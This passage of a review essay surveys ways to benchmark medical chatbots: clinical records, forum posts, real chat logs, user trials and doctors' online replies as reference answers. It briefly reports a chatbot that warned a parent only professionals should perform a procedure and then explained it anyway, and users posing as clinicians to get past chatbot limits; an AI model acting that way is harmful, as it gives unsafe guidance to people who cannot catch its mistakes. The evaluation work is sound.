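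Some entries in a record are more certain than others. A potassium level is a measurement, and a surgeon who removes an appendix can see that it is inflamed. A diagnosis of pneumonia is often a judgment based on symptoms and a hazy X-ray. MIRA matched the discharge diagnosis in 98.6% of appendicitis cases but 72.4% of pneumonia cases, and the physicians also did relatively badly on pneumonia. The disease may be harder to diagnose, but Ferber and colleagues warn that a single label can also misrepresent a model's accuracy, because some of what the doctors knew at the time may not have been recorded.

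Other entries are opinions, such as urgency ratings. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compared seven models with the ratings that 25 emergency physicians gave 39,375 patients on arrival at a Greek hospital. The best models gave the same rating as whichever doctor was on duty 61.7% of the time, so the figure measures agreement with that doctor's opinion. Urgency is also what the woman with the sore calf most needs a chatbot to judge correctly, so the most useful entry in a record can be a doctor's opinion.

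Physicians can review the reference answers, but some errors remain. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) wrote the 2,996 questions in *LLMEval-Med*, mainly in Chinese, from hospital records and expert-designed scenarios. The questions cover medical knowledge, language understanding, reasoning, text generation, and safety and ethics. Ten physicians checked a sample and judged 86% of it factually correct, compared with 70% for MedQA, a set of exam questions.

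Each question comes with a reference answer and a checklist that separates core requirements from secondary ones. GPT-4o scores most answers from 0 to 5, and an answer counts as usable if it gets at least 4. For a knowledge question, a 4 means the answer meets all the core requirements but misses a secondary one. On 677 randomly chosen questions, DeepSeek-R1 did best, with 64.2% of its answers usable, followed by o1-preview with 61.2%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 84.2% on medical knowledge but only 44.3% on text generation. All thirteen models tested date from early 2025 or before. Errors in the reference answers probably don't explain the low scores, because three of the models averaged 57% on items that every physician had accepted.

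GPT-4o agreed with human graders 92.36% of the time on whether an answer was usable. Agreement was much lower for text generation, where GPT-4o often passed answers that people had rejected. In a safety test, that error is more dangerous than rejecting a good answer, and Zhang and colleagues used human grades for text generation instead.

*LLMEval-Med* also draws only partly on clinical records. Its introduction contrasts its questions with material from the public internet, but an appendix lists public datasets among the sources, including exam questions and a Chinese question-and-answer collection. One published example asks about the electron density of a hydroxyl group, a topic unlikely to appear in a hospital note. Without separate scores for each source, the results can't show whether the questions drawn from records test models better than the rest.

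### Models trained to talk to patients

DISC-MedLLM, a Chinese model built for patient consultations, came last in *LLMEval-Med*, with about 11% of its answers usable. Asked to write up the case of a patient with a clotting disorder, it gave general advice instead of a medical record and missed the urgency of a possible deep vein thrombosis.

Xie, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Doctor-Centric Medical AI with LLMs through Workflow-Aligned Tasks and Benchmarks*, found the same weakness in other models of this type. They surveyed doctors about the help they wanted and built DoctorFLAN, a dataset covering 22 tasks such as differential diagnosis and surgical planning. On its 550 test questions, three models built to advise patients averaged between 3.7 and 4.3 out of 10, while GPT-4 scored 8.4. DISC-MedLLM scored 4.2, compared with 6.6 for Baichuan-13B-Chat, the general model it most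 closely resembles. Xie and colleagues attribute these models' poor results partly to their training on online consultations, which cover only some of a doctor's work.

This finding is about training data, so it doesn't show that online consultations make poor test data. DoctorFLAN also doesn't test models on hospital records. Its questions come mainly from an exam site, an existing collection of language tasks and an online medical encyclopedia, and GPT-4 polished the answers. The models that did badly are also small and old, so the training method may have contributed as much to their poor results as the consultations did.

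The finding does suggest that a chatbot can be good at answering patients without being good at doctors' work, or the reverse. If so, a high score on one can't replace a test of the other, which is as much a problem for advocates of records as for advocates of patients' questions. Xie and colleagues prefer doctors' tasks because they want chatbots to assist doctors, who can catch a model's mistakes, rather than patients, who often can't. That preference makes sense for their purpose, but a chatbot for the public needs to be tested on what it tells people who can't catch its mistakes.

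### What the clinician has already done

Clinicians also decide what belongs in a note, besides replacing the patient's wording with their own. Schwethelm and colleagues acknowledge that discharge summaries reflect what clinicians selected in hindsight and may omit distracting observations, alternative explanations and doubts. A model that reads in the note about the calf that the patient had no chest pain is given the answer to a question it might never have asked.

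Making the model request each finding solves only part of the problem, because the hospital ran only the tests that its doctors considered worthwhile. If the model asks for any other test, the program reports that the result is unavailable, which hints that the doctors suspected something else.

MIRA's simulated patient has a similar limitation. It is a second language model that answers questions only from the history in the clinician's notes, so it can't supply anything the clinician left out. It gave consistent answers to reworded questions 99.4% of the time and never revealed the diagnosis early, which makes the comparison between MIRA and the doctors fair. Ferber and colleagues acknowledge that real patients are less orderly. They also tried an anxious patient and one convinced of having cancer, among other variations, and found no statistically reliable drop in accuracy, but these variations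 didn't add the missing history.

Hospital patients are also sicker than most people who have a health question. Everyone in the Hager and colleagues test had one of four serious diseases, and 40% had appendicitis. Suppose that a chatbot warns of appendicitis in 95% of people who have it and 10% of people who don't. The share of its warnings that are correct in this group would be

(0.95 × 0.40) ÷ (0.95 × 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.60) = 0.86.

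If only 1% of the chatbot's users with stomach pain had appendicitis, the share would be

(0.95 × 0.01) ÷ (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.99) = 0.09.

The error rates and the 1% are invented, but the point holds for any test made up of seriously ill patients. A chatbot can look accurate on such a test and still send ten worried people to the hospital for every one who needs to go.

Records of emergency patients who went home can help measure overcaution. In a separate test, a modified version of MIRA decided whether to admit 80 patients with pneumonia or a clot in the lung. It admitted all 38 who needed a bed, along with 9 of the 42 who could have gone home. However, even those who could go home had a serious diagnosis, and hospital records don't include people who stay at home with a harmless ache.

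### Chatbots that read their users' records

Supporters of records can reply that some public chatbots now read them. In January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* that users could connect their medical records through b.well, a company that links US health data. OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* now lists supported US hospital systems, the clinic chain One Medical, the testing company Function Health and Apple Health as possible sources. Once the data have synced, users can ask questions that draw on them anywhere in ChatGPT.

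A chatbot with this access has to understand discharge summaries and blood results, so a test without any records would miss part of its job. But people can also ask health questions without connecting their records, and a connected record describes past care. The record of the woman with the sore calf could include the name of the blood pressure pill she has forgotten, but not the swelling that began today or her plan to massage her calf. She would have to describe those herself, and the chatbot would have to combine her account with the older notes. Neither the abdominal pain cases nor the r/AskDocs posts test whether a chatbot can combine the two.

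### Patients' questions with hospital notes attached

Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025), in *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course*, tried to combine the two kinds of data. Their benchmark, ArchEHR-QA, pairs questions that patients or relatives posted on HealthCareMagic with excerpts from MIMIC notes. They searched for posts by people who seemed to have recently left the hospital, then used a search program to find the ten most similar discharge summaries for each post. Two researchers read these and kept only notes that could answer the question. They sometimes edited the post to match the note, for example by changing "mother" to "father". The benchmark has 134 cases, 104 with notes from intensive care and 30 with notes from the emergency department.

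In one case, a relative describes a 59-year-old man's operation for an aortic aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the body's main artery, and asks "why did they do this surgery?????" According to the clinical note, the aneurysm had ruptured. The model has to answer in at most 75 words and cite the sentences of the note that support its answer. Clinicians have labeled each sentence of the note as essential, supplementary or not relevant.

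What the benchmark calls factuality measures how well the model's citations match the essential sentences:

- precision = essential sentences cited ÷ all sentences cited
- recall = essential sentences cited ÷ all essential sentences
- factuality = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In the aneurysm case, sentences 1 and 2 are essential and sentence 3, about the man's heart stopping twice, is supplementary. A model that cites all three has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.8. The clinician who wrote the reference answer cited the same three sentences and would also score 0.8. The published results come from pooling the citations from all cases and then applying the formula.

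A second score, relevance, averages six measures, including BLEU and ROUGE, of how closely the answer resembles the clinician's in wording or meaning. The overall score is the mean of factuality and relevance. Llama 4 did best of the three models that Soni and Demner-Fushman tried, with 51.8% for factuality, 32.7% for relevance and 42.3% overall. *Automated Evaluation can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* (2025) later covered 28 systems, mostly from a public competition. Their overall scores ranged from 23.8% to 48.5%.

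These figures don't mean that more than half of the answers were wrong. The clinicians who reviewed the sentence labels agreed with only 77.1% of them, so even a careful reader would score well below 100%. A simple program that copied the sentences most similar to the question scored 38.2% overall, about the same as some of the language models. Correct citations also don't guarantee a correct answer. One model rightly said that a patient had received antibiotics for pneumonia, but added that a chest X-ray had shown low oxygen levels, which an X-ray can't measure. Another answer said there was no specific order for taking the medicines, although the note called for gradually reducing a steroid.

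ArchEHR-QA combines patients' questions, mostly in their own wording, with clinical notes that supply facts for checking the answers. But the model also receives a clinician's short version of each question, so someone else has already worked out what the patient wants to know. By the 2026 competition, the dataset had grown to 167 cases, according to *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026). The competition also made producing the short version a separate task, in which systems had to turn the patient's message into a clinician's question of at most 15 words, according to *Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026). This task tests whether a model can find the request in a rambling message, but it also rewards leaving out the fears and mistaken beliefs that a good reply might need to address.

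The notes also belong to different people from the ones who wrote the questions, so an answer that is true of the man in the Boston record can be false of the man whose relative wrote the post. This doesn't matter much for testing whether a model can find and explain information, but it means the benchmark can't measure whether the advice would have helped the person who asked. Most of the questions are about care that has already taken place, so they seldom test decisions about whether to seek care. Messages that patients send to their doctors through hospital portals would come with the right record, but Soni and Demner-Fushman note that researchers have studied such messages without making the datasets public.

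## The case for testing with people who use chatbots

The woman with the sore calf wrote her forum post for a doctor, and the hospital staff wrote her note mainly for each other, so neither text is a message to a chatbot. Some researchers therefore regard both as stand-ins, and would rather study what people type to a chatbot and what they do after reading its answer. Logs of real conversations can show what people type, but finding out what they do next takes a trial, or at least a study with live users. Raman and colleagues argue that no benchmark can replace such studies, however good its questions, because a benchmark doesn't include the user's decision.

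### What people type

In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) built HealthChat-11K, a dataset of about 11,000 real health conversations containing about 25,000 user messages. They started from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two large public logs of people talking to chatbots, and dropped toxic and non-English conversations. They then had Gemini 1.5 Pro remove conversations that weren't about health, along with fiction, sexual content and requests for school essays, which left about 37,000. A stricter prompt, with examples of what to reject, reduced these to about 16,000. Finally, the researchers removed about 500 more unsuitable conversations and 2,000 duplicates, along with any conversation in which more than half of the user's messages were off topic.

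Not all of the conversations come from patients. A public health expert checked a sample of 300 and agreed with 85% of Gemini's decisions to include a conversation. Paruchuri and colleagues also warn that a well-read patient can be hard to tell from a student or researcher, and that some users pretend to be clinicians to get past a chatbot's limits on health advice.

The average message is only 24 tokens long, and 55% of the conversations have a single turn. One of the examples is simply "What is a vasectomy?" The average r/AskDocs post in MedRedQA has 232 tokens, nearly ten times as many. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the 24-token average includes follow-up messages and the 232 covers opening posts only. But even if every follow-up in HealthChat-11K had been blank, the opening messages would average only

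24 × 25,000 ÷ 11,000 ≈ 55 tokens.

So a chatbot tested on forum posts usually gets more information than these users would give it. The woman with the sore calf might have typed "calf swollen after flight, clot?" and left out her age, her medication and her plan to massage the leg. But the figures don't show that the same person writes less to a chatbot than to a doctor. Under the rules of r/AskDocs, posters should include a short profile, and they have good reason to include everything because they may get only one reply. Many chatbot users want a definition or some advice about diet, and a short question is enough for that.

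The logs also contain leading questions, in which the user asks whether a particular drug will work for a condition instead of asking what would work best. These make up about 23% of the messages that ask about treatment. Two clinicians read the same 75 leading questions. One judged that 26 asked about an inappropriate treatment and the other judged that 28 did, but they agreed on only 18. The share of inappropriate requests is therefore 24% if both clinicians must agree and 48% if one clinician's judgment is enough.

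In one conversation, a parent wanted to perform a medical procedure on their child at home. The chatbot correctly replied that only professionals should do it, but then explained how to do it. Sambara and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-5's answers to r/AskDocs posts. Forum posts can therefore reveal at least some of the failures that occur when people use chatbots.

### What people do with the answer

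The trial that Raman and colleagues reanalyzed is the main evidence that an accurate model can be of little help to the person using it. Andrew Bean, Rebecca Payne and colleagues published it in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. The trial compared people who used a language model with people who didn't. Participants had to identify the condition in a medical scenario and choose what to do about it, from self-care to going to the hospital. Three physicians wrote the scenarios and four others reviewed them. The table shows how often the models were right when given the whole scenario, and how often people were right when they used a model.

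| Task | Model alone | People using a model |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the condition | 95% | 34% |
| Choose what to do | 56% | 44% |

People with a model did no better than people without one.

In the reanalysis, accuracy in identifying the condition fell to 64% when members of the public wrote the messages and the exchange ran over several turns. Raman and colleagues attribute the remaining 30-point drop to what people did with the answers. For example, a chatbot might mention the right condition among several others, and the user might pick the wrong one. The 30 points were left over after the other steps, so they may include effects that the reanalysis didn't separate. If the estimate is roughly right, more realistic test messages could close only about half the gap.

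The second row of the table matters more to the woman with the sore calf, who has to decide whether to go to the hospital tonight. On that task, the models alone were wrong 44% of the time, and involving people raised the error rate by another 12 percentage points. A test without participants would therefore have shown most of the problem, as long as it covered what to do as well as what the condition was.

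Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, point out that the participants were acting out scenarios, and ask whether people have the same difficulties with their own health. Someone reading about a swollen leg can't feel whether it's warm, and risks nothing by choosing wrongly. A patient with a swollen leg knows more about it, but may be too worried about the cost of the ER to take in the advice. Real users could therefore do better or worse than 34%. The trial first appeared as a preprint in 2025, so its models are also well behind current ones, which may be better at getting the facts from people.

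### Chatbots that ask for what is missing

Sayres and colleagues at Google tried to build a chatbot that does this and tested it with people who had health questions of their own. In the first study, eight of ten participants preferred a version that asked questions for several turns before answering over one that answered immediately.

In the second study, the chatbot gave an answer and asked its questions in the same message. Only one of ten participants replied to the questions directly. The chatbot's answers were long and the questions appeared in different places, so people often overlooked the questions. One participant took them for "rhetorical questions to consider". Sayres and colleagues then moved the answer into a side column, leaving only the questions in the main conversation.

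They compared this final version, called Wayfinding AI, with an ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash chatbot. Each of 130 people used both, in random order. Specific clarifying questions appeared in 88% of Wayfinding AI's first replies and 8% of Gemini's. Conversations about what was causing a person's symptoms averaged 5.0 turns with Wayfinding AI and 3.3 with Gemini. Participants found Wayfinding AI more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but they had no clear preference for which to use next time.

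Because the study measured satisfaction and the researchers told participants not to act on what they read, it can't show that the extra questions led to more accurate answers or better decisions. The two chatbots also differed in layout, so the questions alone may not explain the ratings. But a benchmark would probably have missed what the second study found, because a chatbot gets credit under a rubric for asking about chest pain wherever the question appears, even if most users would never notice it.

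A chatbot also has to ask the right questions, and researchers can test that without real users. In *MedRoundsQA*, where one model plays the patient, reviewers examined 943 consultations that ended in a wrong diagnosis. In 30% of them, the model playing the doctor never asked the few questions that would have settled the diagnosis. In another 40%, it gathered enough evidence but still hedged or recommended general tests.

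### Can a benchmark imitate real use?

OpenAI tried to write realistic health conversations in advance for HealthBench, its rubric-based benchmark. The 262 physicians involved came from 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), and contributed over 11 months, according to *Health-SCORE* (2026). The benchmark covers 49 languages and has about 48,000 scoring criteria, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The conversations resemble chatbot chats, but the physicians and OpenAI created them rather than collecting them from users, and Paruchuri and colleagues class them as synthetic.

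The model being tested reads a conversation and answers only the user's last message. GPT-4.1 grades the answers, and OpenAI found that its decisions matched physicians' judgments about as often as physicians' matched each other. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that HealthBench averages the scores of all the answers and then limits the average to between 0 and 1. An answer with a negative score, such as one that only recommended massaging the calf, therefore lowers the average.

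A model with a good average score can still give dangerous answers. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that leading models doubled their average HealthBench scores within a year, but their worst-case performance was a third lower. They also remained unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing facts.

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) makes a broader criticism, which also applies to HealthBench, that tests with invented patients can't show how often real questions get unsafe answers or which users get them. The study examined real ChatGPT health conversations from users in four Global South countries who had reported their demographic details. It scored each answer both on its own and against what the model could have known about the user. Answers did not become safer as OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT's models.

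That finding is hard to reconcile with the doubling of HealthBench scores, although the two results may concern different models. HealthBench also rewards qualities such as completeness and clear communication, so a model can improve its score without becoming safer. The comparison gives a reason to doubt that a rising HealthBench score means safer advice, but proving that HealthBench misses the failures found in real conversations would require testing the same models with the same definition of safety.

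OpenAI's newer benchmark, HealthBench Professional, doesn't settle the matter because it covers a different group of users, clinicians. OpenAI released it in April 2026 alongside ChatGPT for Clinicians, as Becker's Physician Leadership reported in *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. *MDIA* (2026) says OpenAI selected the 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations that clinicians had with a chatbot. The scoring corrects for length, according to *InclusionMed* (2026), because an answer's length can affect an automated grade.

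The medical content of the criteria seems sound. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects real treatment outcomes, compared all 1,135 criteria with clinical guidelines, mostly with the help of a language model. It set aside 150 that weren't about medicine. Of the other 985, the guidelines supported 881 (89%) and contradicted 28. But an answer can follow the guidelines and still fail to persuade anyone to go to the hospital. *MDIA* also warns of a possible conflict of interest when a company that sells models supplies the benchmark for them.

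*PatientAgentBench* (2026) is closer to public use because it tests chatbots meant for patients. The leading models passed its clinical safety check in 97–99% of conversations, while the weakest passed in 56%. GPT-5.5, for instance, declined to recommend a beta-blocker to a patient with asthma, where a more generic answer would have missed the danger. These results are encouraging for the newest models, but they also strengthen the case for studying users. If nearly every answer is safe, much of the remaining risk may lie in what people leave out and how they act on what they read.

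### A hundred patients in Boston

Google has tested AMIE, a chatbot built on Gemini 2.5, with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital that supplied the MIMIC records. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes the study, which recruited 100 adults who had booked an urgent appointment at the hospital's primary care practice. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before the visit. AMIE asked about the problem and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, who received the transcript. The analysis covers the 98 patients who then attended their appointments.

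Eight weeks later, three physicians who hadn't seen AMIE's suggestions read each patient's record and decided on the most reasonable final diagnosis. So, unlike ArchEHR-QA, the study paired a patient's own words with a record of what later happened to that patient.

AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final one in 88 of the 98 cases (90%). The final diagnosis was among the first three in 73 cases and was first in 55. Tests had confirmed the final diagnosis in only 46 cases, so the others depended on a doctor's judgment. Physicians who didn't know which answers were AMIE's rated its diagnoses and treatment plans about as highly overall as those of the clinic's own staff, but found the staff's plans more practical and cost-effective. The staff had more information than AMIE because they could examine the patients, and they could also read AMIE's transcript, which may have influenced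 their conclusions.

A physician watched all 100 chats through screen sharing and could stop any that seemed likely to cause harm. None had to be stopped, which is reassuring, but 100 chats are too few to rule out an uncommon danger. If each chat has a probability p of needing to be stopped, the chance of seeing no stops in 100 chats is (1 − p)^100, which is about 5% when p is 0.03. The result is therefore compatible with a risk of up to about 3 in 100.

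Brodeur and colleagues report that supervisors spoke up on three occasions, once because AMIE had placed a past operation in the future. Schaekermann announced the study's publication in The Lancet in October 2026 (*Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*). Live Well News later reported that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats (*Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients*, 2026). Under either count, patients had a safeguard that users of a public chatbot don't have.

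The patients were also a selected group. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients, anyone with a mental health complaint and anyone without a laptop or desktop computer. Everyone had already decided to see a doctor, so the study can't show whether AMIE would have sent the woman with the sore calf to the hospital. The patients knew a doctor was watching, which may have changed what they wrote. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the work.

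Even so, the patients revealed things that a record or an actor might not have. Two had to leave the study because one wanted to discuss a pregnancy and the other their mental health, instead of the reason for the visit in their charts. Patients also rated AMIE's conversations lower than did the physicians who read the transcripts, or the actors who played patients in earlier studies.

### Cost, privacy and missing answers

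Testing with people is slow and expensive. The Boston study took from April to November 2025 to complete 100 chats, with seven physicians taking turns to supervise. Recruitment was so slow that the researchers raised the payment for a chat from $25 to $50. Halfway through, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the results combine two models. The study appeared in *The Lancet* in October 2026, and a month later *TeleMedBench* (2026) was using a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, to simulate its patients.

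HealthBench was expensive to build too, but researchers could then run it on each new model without recruiting anyone. Simulated patients can be reused in the same way, although *TeleMedBench* cautions that its checks don't show that its simulator behaves like real patients.

Raman and colleagues reply that developers don't need a full trial for every model. They propose starting with a benchmark, then using a small sample of real messages to check whether the benchmark's questions resemble what users write. Developers would run a behavioral study or a trial only where the way people use the answers could make a large difference. This would save money if people responded similarly to advice from different chatbots. But Sayres and colleagues found that moving the questions on the screen changed how people responded, so results from one chatbot may not hold for the next version.

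Privacy is another obstacle, because the most useful conversations are also the most personal. Public logs avoid part of the problem, but Paruchuri and colleagues suspect people hold back when they know their messages will go into a public dataset. Patients in the Boston study had given written consent, yet fewer than half felt AMIE would keep their information confidential.

Logs also lack reference answers. HealthChat-11K contains old chatbots' replies but no doctors' answers to compare them with, and the two clinicians who read its leading questions often disagreed about which treatments were inappropriate. Physicians can grade new answers directly, as they did for the 888 answers in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, but this again takes their time, and they still can't examine the patient. The Boston researchers could check AMIE's suggestions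 only because every patient in the analysis later saw a doctor. Someone who stays at home after reading a chatbot's answer leaves no doctor's assessment to check that answer against, and wrongly reassuring that person may be a chatbot's most dangerous mistake.

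## Whether a doctor's online reply can serve as the correct answer

A platform exchange includes a doctor's answer, which a chatbot log lacks, and most benchmarks built from such exchanges treat that answer as correct. Abrar and colleagues told their model judges to regard it as the truth, and the judge in ThReadMed-QA scored chatbots against the professionals' replies. But the answer often came from a volunteer or someone paid a small fee, who wrote a few sentences about a patient they had never examined. If many of these replies are poor, a benchmark that rewards agreement with them will penalize good chatbots.

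### The forum doctors and ChatGPT

*Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test of such replies. The researchers randomly chose 195 questions that verified physicians had answered on r/AskDocs in October 2022 and put each one to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Three health professionals from a team of five read each question with both replies, in random order and with phrases that identified the chatbot removed. They preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. By their average ratings, 78.5% of the chatbot's replies were good or better, compared with 22.1% of the physicians', and 2.6% were below "acceptable", compared with 27.2% of the physicians'.

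For a benchmark, the 27.2% of physicians' replies that raters found less than acceptable matter more than the preference. If all the replies became reference answers, a flawless chatbot that disagreed with that 27.2% could score at most 72.8%, while a chatbot that repeated all the physicians' mistakes could score 100%. This is a worst case, because a curt or incomplete reply can still recommend the right thing.

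The study doesn't show how many replies were wrong. The raters considered accuracy as part of quality but didn't score it separately. They were also coauthors of the paper, and nobody had validated the rating scales. The chatbot's replies were also much longer, averaging 211 words to the physicians' 52. When Ayers and colleagues looked only at the longer half of the physicians' replies, the preference for the chatbot fell to 71.4%, and for the longest quarter it fell to 62.0%. So length probably explains some, but not all, of the preference.

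The published examples suggest that raters could prefer a reply without thinking it medically better. One person had run into a metal bar and had a lump, a headache and a sore neck. The physician listed eight warning signs that would require a trip to the emergency room. The three raters gave this reply a higher average quality score than the chatbot's, 4.67 against 4.33 out of 5, yet all of them preferred the chatbot's. Another person had had a cough for three or four weeks. The physician suggested that it might be mild asthma and proposed trying an inhaler, while the chatbot recommended fluids, a humidifier and a visit to a health care provider. Two of the three raters preferred the physician's reply, which was much shorter but contained a more useful idea.

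A newer study, *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues, 2026), compares physicians' replies on r/AskDocs with answers from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It uses 50 questions collected from the forum in June 2025, each with the physician's reply that had the most votes. Nguyen and colleagues chose MedRedQA's reference answers in nearly the same way. Four doctors rated the physicians' replies and the models' answers on ten qualities, such as accuracy, safety and completeness. On nine of the ten, at least 45% of the ratings for the physicians' replies were negative. The physicians did worse than the models on every quality except citing sources.

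Cornelisse and colleagues caution that these are examples of public replies and don't measure how well physicians perform. That caution is fair to physicians, but it doesn't solve the problem for the benchmarks, which use this kind of reply as the correct answer.

### Where the doctors did better

Hannover Medical School in Germany runs a center that answers clinicians' questions about medication. Physicians and pharmacists draft each reply and a senior physician approves it. The team roughly estimates that this process takes 30 to 120 minutes. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) gave 70 consecutive queries from 2023 to ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, and had three doctors compare its replies with the center's. The most experienced, a clinical pharmacologist with 23 years of practice, preferred the center's reply in all 70 cases. The other two preferred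 it in 69 and 68 cases.

The pharmacologist found factual errors in 55.7% of the chatbot's replies and 17.1% of the center's. One chatbot reply described Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller. The center's worst errors were mostly omissions, such as failing to mention that aspirin and the anticoagulant tinzaparin together increase the risk of bleeding. Even so, reference answers that a specialist team has drafted and checked can apparently contain errors about one time in six.

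Two other comparisons fall between these extremes. *MedBot vs RealDoc* (Weber, Noll and colleagues, 2025) used 103 questions from EXABO, an online expert board for rare lung diseases. Four physicians, who didn't know that AI was involved, rated the correctness of GPT-4's answers at 4.24 out of 5 on average and the board's at 3.70. BioMistral 7B, a small medical model, averaged 3.25. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients* (2025), 17 Chinese oncologists supplied 4,257 of their own text consultations with cancer patients, and GPT-4 answered the same messages. Three other oncologists judged nearly all the replies accurate, both the doctors' and GPT-4's.

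| Source of the doctors' replies | Who wrote them | Model | Who rated them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/AskDocs | Unpaid volunteers | GPT-3.5 | Five health professionals | Chatbot preferred in 78.6% of evaluations |
| Hannover drug information center | Hospital staff, with senior approval | GPT-3.5, in German | Three doctors | Doctors preferred in 97–100% of cases |
| EXABO | Expert board for rare lung diseases | GPT-4 with reference documents | Four physicians | Chatbot rated more correct, 4.24 to 3.70 |
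| Chinese text consultations | Oncologists who shared their own records | GPT-4 | Three oncologists and 20 patients | Fully accurate: doctors 95–98%, chatbot 92–97% |

The r/AskDocs and Hannover studies disagree most sharply, but both used GPT-3.5, so a difference in model can't explain their results. The doctors' circumstances plausibly could. A volunteer on Reddit may answer between other tasks, whereas the Hannover staff answer as part of their job and have a colleague check their work. The questions also differed. Nearly all the Hannover queries came from physicians and concerned particular patients, and more than half involved drug interactions. Krichevsky and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may cope with lay questions but not with professional ones. *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery* (2026) gives that idea some support. It deliberately used general questions that chatbots could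 be expected to answer, and the chatbots scored higher than a group of experts for accuracy and completeness.

Neither explanation is complete. Krichevsky and colleagues cite a Danish study of a similar service for clinicians, in which raters judged GPT-3.5's answers at least as good as the physicians' in 39 of 49 cases. Those raters knew which answers were the chatbot's. The Hannover raters weren't supposed to know, but they identified at least 69 of the 70 chatbot replies, so their opinion of AI could have affected their ratings. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* (2025), which repeated the r/AskDocs comparison with laypeople as raters, found that they rated a reply as more empathetic when they believed a physician had written it, regardless of who actually had.

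In the EXABO results, the same doctors' replies beat one model and lost to another, so the choice of model clearly matters. As models improve, a doctor's reply is more likely to be the worse of the two answers, so a benchmark that measures agreement with doctors' replies becomes least reliable for the best models.

The oncologists' messages are the strongest evidence for using doctors' replies as the correct answer. The panel judged 95.1% of the doctors' replies fully accurate when patients wanted an explanation, and 98.0% when they wanted help with a decision. GPT-4's figures were 92.4% and 96.9%. However, only 17 of the 60 invited oncologists took part, and doctors who share their own consultations may be more careful than average. The researchers also removed the chatbot's recommendations to seek professional advice before anyone rated the replies, even though those recommendations are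 relevant to a safety comparison.

The paper's statistics also need caution. It reports a significant difference in accuracy for decisions but not for explanations. An ordinary chi-square test on the published counts gives the reverse, with p-values of about 0.1 for decisions and 0.001 for explanations. The differences are small either way.

The choice of raters made a larger difference, which a benchmark based only on clinicians' ratings would not show. The oncologists on the panel found the chatbot more empathetic than the doctors, but the 20 patients disagreed, especially about messages that involved a decision. The patients rated 93% of the doctors' replies to those messages as at least moderately trustworthy, compared with 51% of the chatbot's.

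### What patients get from the platforms

In the comparisons above, raters judged written replies without knowing what was wrong with the patient. Standardized patients avoid this problem because they are people trained to present a scripted illness, so researchers can compare the doctor's diagnosis with the one in the script. The doctor doesn't know that the case is invented.

In *Validity of Patients' Online Reviews at China's Top Three Direct-to-Consumer Teleconsultation Platforms*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) sent 33 standardized patients with 11 different cases to the three platforms for 530 consultations, roughly half by text and half by phone. Doctors made a completely correct diagnosis in 196 consultations (37%), although the abstract gives 40.92%. The median doctor followed 16% of the items on a checklist drawn from clinical guidelines. In *Assessing quality of direct-to-consumer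 telemedicine in China*, Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2024) made 170 visits to 107 platforms and found a similar share of correct diagnoses, 45%.

Those figures may understate the quality of reference answers. A doctor who can't examine the patient may be right not to commit to a diagnosis, and one who asks few questions can still reach the correct diagnosis. The researchers also chose the cases, which may not resemble the questions in a benchmark. But if even a quarter of the diagnoses in a dataset were wrong, agreement with them would be a poor measure of medical accuracy.

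Results also depend on the platform. For *Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine*, Song, Gong and colleagues (2024) had college students pose as a patient with hives or the parent of a child with diarrhea in 594 text consultations. The students used either public hospitals' own platforms or Haodf, the private service that supplied the Chinese half of MedDialog. All the doctors worked at large public hospitals. In 273 consultations (46%), the doctor gave no diagnosis, prescription or referral. Among the rest, the odds of an accurate diagnosis were almost four times as high on Haodf as on the hospital platforms, after adjustment for factors such as the doctor's rank and region. Doctors on Haodf also wrote more, took longer to reply and charged about 40 yuan more per visit. The higher accuracy is somewhat reassuring about MedDialog, but the gap shows that similar doctors can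 give quite different answers under different working conditions.

Pay may affect the quality of online replies. Ameri, Keeling and Salehnejad (2020), in *You Get What You Pay for on Health Care Question and Answer*, collected 900 exchanges from nine English-language sites in 2014 and had two physicians rate the answers. The answerer's expertise was the best predictor of quality, and paid experts gave better answers than unpaid ones. Clearer, more serious questions also got better answers. The data are old, many of the people answering weren't doctors, and the statistical model explained only 26% of the variation in quality. The sites also differed in many ways besides pay, so the study can't show that paying volunteers on r/AskDocs would improve their replies.

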